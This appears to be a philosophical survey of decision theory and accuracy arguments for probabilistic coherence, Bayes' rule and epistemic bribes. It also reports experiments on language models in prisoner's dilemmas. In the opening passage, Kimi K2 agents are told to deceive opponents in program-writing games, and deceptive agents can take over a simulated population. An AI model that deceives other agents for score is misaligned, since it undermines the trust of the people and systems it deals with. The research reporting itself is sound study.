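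They then had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play ten rounds of a game. Each agent wrote ten programs and could read its opponent's last program before writing the next. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents' first programs relied on the opponent's code more than later ones did. The later programs were mostly simple variants of Tit for Tat, which responded to the opponent's moves instead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether reading code would produce cooperation in a single game.

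Deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to model an evolving population, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, in which taking coins makes the other player lose more than the taker gains, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mix.

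### Do the programs support EDT or FDT?

FairBot doesn't follow any decision theory, so its success shouldn't be credited to a theory like FDT, even though Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work. FairBot has no credences, and its code doesn't include payoffs. It would cooperate with a copy of itself even in a game where cooperating was bad for both of them.

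The person who submits the program does have a decision to make, and CDT can also recommend a cooperative program. The other program will read hers, so her choice causally affects what it does. Suppose she expects to meet one of the five programs in the table and is choosing between DefectBot and PrudentBot. PrudentBot earns one point more than DefectBot against FairBot or another PrudentBot, and the same against the rest. Under CDT, she should submit PrudentBot if she thinks there is any chance of meeting FairBot or PrudentBot.

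This depends on the other program being able to see what she has chosen. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap their program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

The theories disagree about what an agent should do once others have read its code. Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms, about to print their answers at the same time. What one prints has no effect on what the other prints, so CDT seems to favour printing "defect". Critch replies that one FairBot cannot defect while the other cooperates. This is true, but a follower of CDT can accept it. If the code already fixes FairBot's answer, FairBot has nothing left to decide. If FairBot could change its answer without changing the code that the other has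 read, it would gain a point by defecting. This is Newcomb's problem again, with the other program as the predictor. FDT has the advantage that its followers cooperate even if they never had a chance to choose their code, but two-boxers already deny that such an advantage shows that a choice is rational.

### Signals of similarity

EDT and CDT can also disagree if the players know how similar they are but can't see each other's rules. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in a single prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that its similarity to the other player was 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

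A follower of CDT who sees the score as a mere correlation will defect whatever the score is. EDT's recommendation depends on how one interprets the score. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, and let the payoffs be 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before. If the other player always defects when not matching your choice, cooperating earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so EDT recommends cooperating when s is above 50%. If the other player instead does the opposite of what you do in those cases, defecting earns 3 − 2s on average, and s has to be above 75%. The models usually used the first assumption and occasionally the second.

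Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but went back to defecting above that. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, and as similarity rose, it increasingly included the argument that similar players would reach the same decision. It rarely mentioned the total payoff for both players.

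This behavior resembles EDT, except that the models also responded to scores that a follower of EDT would ignore. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, so it gave no information about the other player's choice. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the score as noise, but they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%.

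The researchers also calculated real scores from how often the models gave the same answers to test questions, then had the models play each other. With scores from moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models averaged about 1.7 points, well above the 1 point for mutual defection. With scores from a test of expert knowledge, on which their answers differed more, they averaged 1.02. So high scores helped the models as a group, but they don't protect a model that cooperates because of them. An opponent that ignores the score and defects will get 3 points, and the cooperator will get 0. FairBot avoids this because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too.

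## How does accuracy support the laws of probability?

Accuracy is the natural score for rules about what to believe, as money and points are for rules about what to do. Credences are more accurate the higher they are in truths and the lower they are in falsehoods. Philosophers have used this idea to defend the norm that credences should be coherent, meaning that they should obey the laws of probability. Their case rests on a theorem that, under a large family of scores, anyone with incoherent credences could have had coherent ones that are more accurate however the world turns out. Nobody disputes the theorem, but it is less clear why credences should be judged by a score from that family.

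Under the laws of probability, a necessary truth gets a credence of 1 and a contradiction gets 0. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. It follows that credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

### An example with the Brier score

The most popular measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and adds up the squared errors:

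penalty = Σ (truth value of the claim − credence in the claim)².

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.2 that it won't, which add up to only 0.8. If it rains, her penalty is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.20. If it doesn't, the penalty is (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.00. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would give her a lower penalty in both cases.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
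| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

She can work this out without waiting to see the weather. One set of credences accuracy-dominates another when it has a lower penalty in every possible case.

A graph shows why this happens. The horizontal axis is her credence in rain and the vertical axis is her credence in no rain, so she is at the point (0.6, 0.2). The truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and her penalty is the squared distance from her point to the true one. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between those two possible truths. The nearest coherent pair to hers is (0.7, 0.3), and the step from her point to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, taking that step reduces her squared distance to each end of the line by the square of the step's length, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. This is the difference between the two rows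 of the table.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give an example with three possible outcomes in which one event can't happen without another, as there can't be heavy rain without rain. A person has a credence of 0.95 in heavy rain but only 0.55 in rain. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 in each.

| Credences | Heavy rain | Light rain | No rain |
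| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 in heavy rain, 0.55 in rain | 0.205 | 1.105 | 1.205 |
| 0.75 in each | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

The coherent pairs now fill a triangle with the three possible truths at its corners. The nearest coherent pair lies on the edge between "heavy rain" and "no rain", so moving there reduces the penalties for heavy rain and no rain by 0.08 each, the squared length of the step. The "light rain" corner is on the far side of that edge, so the penalty for light rain falls by more.

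The same thing happens with any finite number of claims. Coherent credences are always averages of the possible truths, weighted by the probabilities of the possible worlds. These averages form a shape without dents or holes. Moving from a point outside such a shape to the nearest point in it reduces the distance to every point in the shape, including the corners.

### The general theorem

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved this result for the Brier score. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a version of it that covers a broader class of measures to argue that rational credences must be coherent. Predd and colleagues extended it to every score that is additive, continuous and strictly proper. A score is additive if the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual claims, and continuous if the penalty never jumps when a credence changes gradually.

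Under a strictly proper score, a person with coherent credences always expects them to have a lower penalty than any others. Suppose her credence in rain is p and she considers switching to x. Under the Brier score, she expects a penalty for that claim of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²,

which is lowest only when x equals p. At a credence of 0.6 she expects 0.24, and she would expect 0.2425 if she switched to 0.65. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It charges −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

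For any score with these three properties, and any finite set of claims, Predd and colleagues prove two things:

1. If a person's credences are incoherent, some coherent credences have a lower penalty in every possible world.
2. If her credences are coherent, no other credences do at least as well in every possible world.

The argument for coherence must show both that incoherent credences have alternatives that are always more accurate and that coherent credences do not. If coherent credences also had such alternatives, having one would not be a fault specific to incoherent credences.

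The second claim has a short proof. Suppose that f is coherent and that some different credences g do at least as well in every world. If we weight the worlds by their probabilities under f, the average penalty for g can't be higher than the average for f. But because the score is strictly proper, f must have a lower average than g with these weights, which is a contradiction.

To prove the first claim, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a quantity that suits the score in use. Let D(y, x) be the extra penalty that someone with coherent credences y would expect from holding x instead. For the Brier score, this is just the squared distance between them. For other scores, D(y, x) may differ from D(x, y), so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, but there is still a unique coherent g for which D(g, f) is smallest. For every coherent y,

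D(y, g) ≤ D(y, f) − D(g, f).

This inequality does the work that Pythagoras' theorem did in the example. Each possible truth is itself a coherent set of credences, with 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one, so it can take the place of y. D(y, f) is then the penalty for f in that world, minus whatever an omniscient person would be charged. The inequality therefore means that g has a lower penalty than f in every world, by at least D(g, f). (Scores that can charge an infinite penalty, like the logarithmic one, need some extra steps.)

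This is a proof over all possible worlds, so it doesn't rely on data about people's actual credences. The environments are all the combinations of truth values that the claims could have. Rules R and S each scored higher in one environment, so their ranking depended on how one combined the scores. Here the coherent alternative does better in every environment, so we don't need to decide how likely each one is.

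But the theorem doesn't show that coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones. If it rains, the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.20, while someone who was certain it would stay dry has coherent credences and a penalty of 2, the highest possible. We need records of people's forecasts to find out who forecasts well. The argument also assumes that the facts don't depend on what the person believes about them.

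### Dutch books

An older argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and de Finetti, uses bets. Suppose the same person treats her credences as fair prices for bets. She is then willing to charge 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker buys both, she receives 80 cents but has to pay him $1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

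This resembles Oesterheld and Conitzer's Monday offer to the follower of CDT, which also leads to a certain loss. But the person can refuse to bet, or notice that the two tickets together must pay $1 and ask for more money. One might conclude that she shouldn't sell both tickets at those prices, rather than that something is wrong with her beliefs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the accuracy argument judges credences by their purely epistemic value, while Dutch book arguments judge them by the results of acting on them, such as losing money to a bookmaker. Credences that break the laws of probability are less accurate than they could be, even if the person who holds them never acts on them. The disadvantage of the accuracy argument is that it needs a particular kind of measure of inaccuracy, whereas people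 broadly agree on how to count money.

### A score that favours incoherence

Another natural option is the absolute-value score, which adds up the errors without squaring them. Suppose that exactly one of three lottery tickets will win. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each ticket has a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ticket wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* compares her with someone who has a credence of zero in each. His credences are incoherent, since one ticket has to win, but his penalty is only 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. With 1,000 tickets, the coherent person's penalty would be 1.998 and his would still be 1.

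The reason is that the absolute-value score isn't strictly proper. Predd and colleagues point out that a person with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for that claim, but only 0.47 if she moves to 0.65. If she moves to 1, she expects 0.40. Under this score, a person expects to do best by rounding every credence above one half up to 1 and every one below one half down to 0. In the lottery, rounding turns each 1/3 into 0.

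In the example with only rain and no rain, no pair of credences dominates another under the absolute-value score. The penalty if it rains and the penalty if it doesn't always add up to 2, so any change that lowers one raises the other. Defenders of the accuracy argument therefore need a reason to reject this score other than its failure to favour coherence.

Some early arguments about how to measure inaccuracy were weak. In 1998 Joyce required that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate. He argued that if a change in someone's credences doesn't make them more accurate, a further change of the same size in the same direction shouldn't either. Patrick Maher replied in 2002 that this supports only the requirement that the halfway set be no more inaccurate, which the absolute-value score meets. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard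 Pettigrew later derived the Brier score from conditions that included measuring inaccuracy by straight-line distance. They gave no reason to prefer this to distance walked along a grid of city blocks, which leads to the absolute-value score.

### Do the better reasons assume coherence?

Joyce gave a more promising argument in 2009. Suppose a person learns that each of the three tickets has a 1/3 chance of winning, and learns nothing else. A credence of 1/3 in each seems to be the only rational response. But if credences of zero were certain to be better, switching to them would also be rational. Joyce concludes that no legitimate score can rank credences of zero higher in every world. He thinks that any coherent credences could match the chances in some possible world, so by the same reasoning none of them is dominated. A similar argument supports strict propriety.

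Alan Hájek objected that some coherent credences couldn't match any objective chances. For example, people have credences about mathematics and ethics, and it is doubtful that a moral claim has an objective chance of being true. Pettigrew has replied on Joyce's behalf. Even if the objection succeeds, the absolute-value score still gives the wrong result in an ordinary lottery.

A more serious worry is that a similar argument would apply to incoherent credences. A mischievous god might tell someone that a certain incoherent set of credences is the uniquely rational response to her evidence. If she ought to adopt whatever credences she learns are uniquely rational, those credences can't be dominated either. Replying that she could only learn this about coherent credences would assume what the accuracy argument is supposed to prove.

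Joyce can answer part of this worry. He assumes that coherent credences are sometimes the right ones to have, which is a weaker claim than his conclusion that incoherent credences are always wrong. We also have an independent reason to match our credences to known chances, whereas the god's statement may be false. But someone who doubts that credences should match chances will not accept this answer, and Joyce's argument gives them no other reason to accept strict propriety.

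J. Robert G. Williams and Pettigrew start instead from Ramsey's remark that if a person is going to have the same credence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, it would generally be best for that credence to equal the proportion that are. They turn this into a test for scores: if someone must have the same credence in every claim on a list, the most accurate credence should be the proportion of the claims that are true. They prove that an additive and continuous score passes this test if and only if it is strictly proper.

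With three tickets and one winner, the total Brier penalty for having the same credence x that each ticket will win is (1 − x)² + 2x², which is lowest at 1/3. The absolute-value penalty is (1 − x) + 2x = 1 + x, which is lowest at zero. This argument doesn't involve chances or rational responses, so it is harder to accuse of circularity. Still, a defender of the absolute-value score could reject the test, because she may think a shared credence should match whichever answer is right for most of the claims, as her score favours.

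The statistician Mark Schervish linked strictly proper scores to betting in 1989, and Ben Levinstein developed the link in 2017. Their idea is to judge a credence by the decisions it would lead to, averaged over many possible decisions. In a simple case, someone offers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a random price t between zero and $1. A person with credence x buys it if t is below x. If it rains, she misses a profit of 1 − t whenever the price is above x. If it stays dry, she loses t whenever the price is below x. Averaged over all prices, these shortfalls are

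∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − x)²/2 if it rains, and ∫₀ˣ t dt = x²/2 if it doesn't.

These are half the Brier penalties. If some prices are more common than others, the same calculation gives other strictly proper scores, as long as no range of prices is left out.

If someone also offers a ticket on no rain at a random price, the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.2 falls short of the best possible buying by an average of 10 cents if it rains and 50 cents if it doesn't. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the figures would be 9 and 49 cents. This calculation looks at each ticket separately, so it doesn't assume that credences in different claims fit together. But it does assume that a person with a credence of 0.6 will pay up to 60 cents for a $1 ticket, and it brings money back into an argument that was supposed to do without it. Someone who isn't interested in any decisions about rain would need another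 reason to care about this score.

I think the betting link is the clearest reason to avoid the absolute-value score in practice, and the lottery is the clearest reason to distrust it as a measure of accuracy.

### Different scores, different improvements

There are many strictly proper scores, and Aaron Bronfman pointed out in unpublished work that what an incoherent person should change may depend on which one is used. For example, the Brier score is still strictly proper if errors about rain count three times as heavily as errors about no rain, though it would be strange to care that much more about a claim than about its negation.

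| Credences in rain and no rain | Equal weights: rain | Equal weights: dry | Triple weight on rain: rain | Triple weight on rain: dry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 1.96 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.49 | 1.69 |

With equal weights, moving to credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in dry weather improves her accuracy whether or not it rains, but moving to 0.65 and 0.35 makes it worse if it rains. With triple weight on rain, moving to 0.65 and 0.35 improves her accuracy whether or not it rains, but moving to 0.7 and 0.3 makes it worse if it stays dry. To dominate the original pair, a coherent pair needs a credence in rain between about 0.68 and 0.71 with equal weights, and between about 0.64 and 0.66 with triple weight. These ranges don't overlap, so no coherent pair dominates the original one on both scores.

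If a person has settled on one score, this doesn't matter to her. If she thinks both are legitimate, she knows that each score favours some change, but any change might leave her worse off on one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that she may then, plausibly, keep her incoherent credences. One response is to argue for a single score, as Leitgeb and Pettigrew did for the Brier score, but this requires a good reason to exclude all the others.

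### How far does the theorem extend?

Levinstein objects to another assumption, additivity, on the grounds that how much a claim matters can depend on how the world turns out. If I meet someone and fall in love, the accuracy of my beliefs about her well-being matters much more than if we never meet. An additive score can give some claims more weight than others, but each claim's weight has to be the same in every world.

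The theorem holds without additivity. Pettigrew announced this result, but his proof had flaws. Michael Nielsen and Pruss (2021, *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*) each found a correct proof at about the same time, using different methods. The score must still be continuous and strictly proper, so the result doesn't answer Levinstein, who shows that a score is no longer strictly proper when its weights vary between worlds in the way he describes.

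Continuity can't simply be dropped as well. Pruss's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) gives a strictly proper score that jumps at even odds (higher scores are better). A person with credences of 0.5 in each of two outcomes scores 1.71 if the first happens and 0.71 if the second does. If she becomes very slightly more confident in the second, the two numbers swap. Suppose the score also gives some incoherent credences 1.2 in both cases. Every coherent person still expects to do better with her own credences, yet no coherent credences score above 1.2 in both cases. Pruss also shows that some discontinuous scores are harmless and identifies the exact condition needed instead.

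The first half of the theorem extends to infinitely many claims better than the second. In *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, Kelley (2020) proves that, for a broad class of additive scores and a countably infinite set of claims, incoherent credences have a coherent alternative that is no worse in any world and better in at least one. If the incoherent credences have a finite penalty in every world, the alternative is better in every world.

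But coherent credences can now be dominated too. Suppose a person is unsure about a whole number, and her credence that it is at least N is 1/√(N + 1) for each N from zero upwards. These credences are coherent. Whatever the number is, the claim that it is at least N is false for every larger N, and each of these false claims adds 1/(N + 1) to her Brier penalty, so her total penalty is infinite. Someone who is certain that the number is 5 always has a finite penalty, even if the number is really 1,000,005 and his penalty is a million. He therefore does better than she does in every world, although his certainty is hardly rational.

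Giving later claims less weight avoids this. Sean Walsh showed that if each claim on the list counts half as much as the one before, the coherent credences are again exactly the undominated ones. But some claims then matter much less than others just because of their place on the list. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, avoid infinite totals by comparing only finitely many forecasts at a time. They call a set of forecasts coherent in this sense if nobody can replace finitely many of them and be sure of lowering the total penalty by at least some fixed amount. For a large class of strictly proper scores, this condition is equivalent to de Finetti's requirement that there be no Dutch book.

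The theorem also depends on which worlds are possible. In some systems of logic, a claim and its negation can both be neither true nor false. Williams argues that the ideal credence in such a claim is zero. This adds (0, 0) to the possible ideal credences in the original example, so the undominated credences fill the triangle between (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Credences of 0.6 and 0.2 lie inside that triangle, so under the Brier score no other credences are certain to do better.

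## Should we hold whatever beliefs would score best?

Philosophers have also used accuracy to say how credences should change when a person learns something. The usual norm is Bayes' rule, or conditionalization. When a person learns E, her new credence in each claim should equal her old credence in that claim given E. There are good accuracy arguments for planning to follow this rule, but like the argument for coherence, they assume that a person's beliefs don't affect the facts. Without that assumption, the credences with the best expected score can be absurd.

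### Planning to update

Suppose a person will look out of the window tomorrow and see either clouds or a clear sky. Her credence is 0.4 in clouds and rain, 0.1 in clouds and no rain, 0.1 in a clear sky and rain, and 0.4 in a clear sky and no rain. Under Bayes' rule, her credence in rain should become 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if she sees clouds and 0.2 if she sees a clear sky. The table compares the Brier penalty she now expects for her credence in rain under this plan and two others.

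| Plan | Credence in rain if cloudy | Credence in rain if clear | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow Bayes' rule | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Become certain | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Ignore the sky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that Bayes' rule does best in general. Let P be the person's present credences. The penalty she expects from a plan is

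Σ P(E) × (the penalty she expects, given E, from the credences that the plan assigns to E),

where the sum runs over everything she might learn. The expectation in brackets uses P(· | E), her present credences given E. These are coherent, so under a strictly proper score they expect themselves to have the lowest penalty. Each bracket is therefore smallest when the plan assigns P(· | E) to E, and a plan that does anything else for some E she thinks possible has a higher total. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents an older proof by Brown that works the same way for decisions of any kind.

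The proof assumes that whatever she becomes certain of is true. Michael Rescorla pointed out that the standard arguments for Bayes' rule share this assumption. Pettigrew (2020) thinks that most people would reject the assumption, and generalises another argument for the rule (described below) so that it works without it.

The proof also concerns a plan made in advance, and she might wonder why she should carry it out once she has seen the clouds. Leitgeb and Pettigrew answer that she should keep her old credences as weights and drop the possibilities the evidence has ruled out. She then picks the credence x in rain for which 0.4(1 − x)² + 0.1x² is lowest, which is again 0.8. Pettigrew gave up this argument for a time but defends it again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). The argument assumes that she should keep trusting the old weights for the remaining possibilities,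 and someone who doubts Bayes' rule may doubt that too. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew, 2010), the same general approach conflicts with Jeffrey conditionalization, a standard rule for evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain.

Greaves and Wallace judge plans by a person's own expectations. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, look instead for an alternative that does better however the world turns out. They add the penalty for her present credences to the penalty for the credences she plans to adopt. For example, suppose a parcel is in one of three rooms and someone will soon tell her whether it is in room C. If it is, she will become certain of that. The table shows her total penalty for three combinations of present credences and plans.

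| Credences now in A, B and C | Planned credences in A and B if not C | Parcel in A | Parcel in B | Parcel in C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.42, 0.21, 0.37 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.74 | 1.83 | 0.62 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.67 |

The top row breaks Bayes' rule. The middle row follows it, since 0.42 is twice 0.21, and has a lower penalty than the top row wherever the parcel is. But correcting only the plan, as in the bottom row, isn't certain to help, because 0.8 happens to be more accurate if the parcel is in A. The argument therefore shows that the combination of credences and plan is faulty, but not which of the two she should change.

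Michael Nielsen later found a counterexample to one claim in Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem and looked for ways to repair the argument. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* states a version for pairs of credences and plans, and points out that a person has the credences and the plan at the same time. So this argument, too, doesn't settle whether she must follow her plan later.

### The children in the garden

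In 2013 Greaves described a case in which denying something obvious seems to make a person's beliefs more accurate overall. Emily is walking in a garden, and a child is plainly playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that the first child is there.

If Emily believes the evidence, x is 1 and each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 in each, which costs 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in all. If she has a credence of zero in the first child, she pays the full penalty of 1 for that claim. But the other ten will then certainly come out, and she can be certain of it at no cost. In general, if she matches her other credences to the chances, her expected penalty is

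(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²,

which rises steadily from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1.

Denying that the first child is there scores better here only because there are more than four children in the summerhouse. But a different score wouldn't remove the problem. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a credence of zero in a truth, so Emily shouldn't deny the child's presence outright. With a credence of 0.05, though, she would expect a penalty of about 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she believed the evidence.

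Greaves calls the offer an "epistemic bribe". Nearly everyone agrees that Emily would be irrational to deny that the child is there. If so, either rational belief isn't a matter of getting the best expected accuracy, or the calculation applies that idea incorrectly.

### Are beliefs acts?

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend the second answer. They agree that if Emily cares only about accuracy, her best available act is to get herself to deny that the child is there, but they don't think this makes the resulting credences rational. In an example they take from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he takes margarine when his list says butter, he should change what is in his basket, but if the detective then writes "butter", she should change her record. Konek and Levinstein hold that acts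 are good when they make the world fit our desires, whereas credences are good when they fit the world.

On their view, a person's credences are irrational if her evidence should lead her to estimate that other credences fit the facts better as the facts now stand. Suppose Emily has denied that the first child is in front of her. The child is still there and the other ten are on their way, so certainty in all eleven claims would have a penalty of zero. Her actual credences have a penalty of 1, so she fails the test. If she instead believes the evidence, no other credences fit the chances better than hers, so she passes even though she expects a penalty of 2.5.

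The weak point is the phrase "given her evidence". After her denial, Emily is certain that there is no first child and that the other ten are coming, so by her own credences she expects a penalty of zero. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle that someone who knows the chances should use them to estimate accuracy, even if her own credences differ from the chances. They admit that this principle doesn't cover every case, because Emily could also be rewarded for being wrong about the chances. The principle is reasonable, but the verdict now depends on respect for evidence as well as the score.

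Konek and Levinstein's test can also be very permissive. In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence x that he will succeed. His expected penalty is x(1 − x), which is lowest if he is certain of success or certain of failure. But every credence passes the test, since each one matches the chance it brings about.

Jennifer Carr has raised doubts about importing decision theory into epistemology. In ordinary decision theory, we compare what would happen if a person took each option. This is why a student is mistaken to skip studying on the grounds that he will either pass or fail anyway. In accuracy arguments, we compare credences while holding the facts fixed, even facts that adopting the credences would change. If we use the ordinary comparison, Emily should take the bribe. If we hold the facts fixed, we can avoid that result,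 but we can no longer appeal to the authority of ordinary decision theory, or say simply that rational credences are a means to accuracy.

Konek and Levinstein reply by comparing belief to choosing a birthday present. You could ensure that your partner gets a present she wants by buying socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. Finding out what she already wants might succeed less often, but it is a better way to choose. They say epistemic norms are likewise means to accuracy that is achieved by fitting one's credences to the world. This is a plausible account of what we want from belief, but it concedes much of Carr's point, because accuracy achieved in this way is a narrower aim than accuracy in general.

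### How similar is this to Newcomb's problem?

Konek and Levinstein's test works like ratifiability, because a person's credences pass only if they still look best given that she holds them. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy earned 5, although another would have earned 10. Here, the only credences that pass have an expected penalty of 2.5, although others would have a penalty of 1.

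But Emily's credence causes the other children to come out, while taking one box doesn't cause the million to be there. So if we treat denial as an act, CDT recommends it, just as EDT and FDT do, and the usual argument for two-boxing gives no reason against denial.

A small change makes the garden a real Newcomb problem. Suppose that an hour ago the other children decided whether to come out, based on an accurate prediction of Emily's credence. Denying that there is a child in front of her is still good evidence that the others all came out, so EDT still favours denial. CDT favours believing in the child, because this avoids a penalty of 1 whatever the others have done, much as a two-boxer gains $1,000 by taking the second box.

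Even then, a one-boxer can have true beliefs about the boxes, the predictor and her own choice, whereas Emily can get the lower penalty only by being wrong about something she can see. So someone could recommend one-boxing and still think Emily's denial is irrational.

### Credences about one's own credences

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that incoherent credences can be more accurate than coherent ones when a claim is about the believer's own credence, as in "my credence in this claim is below 0.5". Konek and Levinstein give a similar case, in which an insecure boss will promote Alice if and only if her credence that he will is below 0.5.

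| Credences in promotion and no promotion | Penalty if he promotes her | Penalty if he doesn't | Penalty she would actually get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The credences in the top row add up to 1.5, so they are incoherent. As the dominance theorem requires, the coherent credences in the middle row have a lower penalty whether or not Alice gets the promotion. But if she adopted them, her boss would promote her and her penalty would be 1.125. The lowest penalty she can actually get with coherent credences is 0.5, twice her penalty with the incoherent ones.

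This doesn't show that incoherence is rational, because Alice is taking a bribe, as Emily does. In the top row, Alice is certain that her boss won't promote her, yet she keeps a credence of 0.5 that he will, because lowering it would make him promote her. By Konek and Levinstein's test, she should prefer credences of 0 and 1, which are coherent and fit the facts perfectly.

Alice can't adopt those credences without making them inaccurate, and no other credences pass the test either. Konek and Levinstein accept that she will be irrational whatever she believes. They compare her with someone choosing between two buttons, where the button she prefers always pays $50 and the other pays $100. Many people will be reluctant to accept a norm that nobody in Alice's position could follow. However, the case assumes that Alice knows exactly what her credences are. If she couldn't tell whether her credence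 was just below 0.5, a credence near 0.5 might fit her evidence well enough.

### Coherent and still unreasonable

Most of our beliefs don't affect the facts they are about, so the dominance theorem applies to them. But coherent credences can still be foolish. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair but has a credence of 0.9 that it will land heads and 0.1 that it will land tails. Her credences are coherent, and no others are certain to do better. If the coin lands heads, her penalty is 0.02, while someone with even credences has a penalty of 0.5.

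The Principal Principle, which David Lewis named, rules this out by requiring credences to match known chances. Pettigrew defends it by changing what counts as dominance. On his account, credences are irrational if some alternative has higher expected accuracy under every chance function that might be the true one. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is either 40% or 60%, credences of 0.9 in heads and 0.1 in tails have an expected penalty of 0.98 if the chance is 40% and 0.66 if it is 60%. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are better in both cases, with expected penalties of 0.56 and 0.48.

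But if the coin lands heads, the person with a credence of 0.9 was more accurate. She can ask why she should care about expected accuracy calculated from the chances when her own credences give a different result. The natural answer is that the chances are a better guide than her hunch, which is true but very close to the principle the argument was supposed to justify.

Bayes' rule doesn't correct bad starting credences, or priors. A person could start with priors on which a long run of heads makes tails almost certain on the next toss. After twenty heads in a row she would confidently expect tails, and she would be following the plan she had expected to be most accurate. Greaves and Wallace's proof calculates expected accuracy from her own priors, so it gives her no reason to change them.

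The principle of indifference constrains priors by requiring equal credences in a set of possibilities when there is no evidence about them. Pettigrew has derived it by adding a rule to minimise the worst possible penalty. In the parcel example, starting credences of 1/3 in each room receive a penalty of 0.67 wherever the parcel is, while credences of 0.42, 0.21 and 0.37 receive a penalty of 0.94 if it is in room B. But someone who cares about accuracy needn't be this cautious. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2025), a review of a book by Pettigrew, quotes William James's remark that knowing the truth and avoiding error are separate commands. Pettigrew now thinks people may rationally differ in how much risk of error they accept, and that this makes a range of priors rational. Leitgeb and Pettigrew had already found that the distinctive claim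 of objective Bayesianism, which is roughly the principle of indifference, needs an assumption beyond accuracy.

The result also depends on which possibilities one counts. If the only question is whether the parcel is in room C, the cautious credence is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Konek and Levinstein measure accuracy over the finest possibilities a person can distinguish, which gives 1/3 here. But if she knew that a parcel in room C must be in one of the room's two cupboards, she would have four possibilities to count, and her credence in room C would go back to 1/2.

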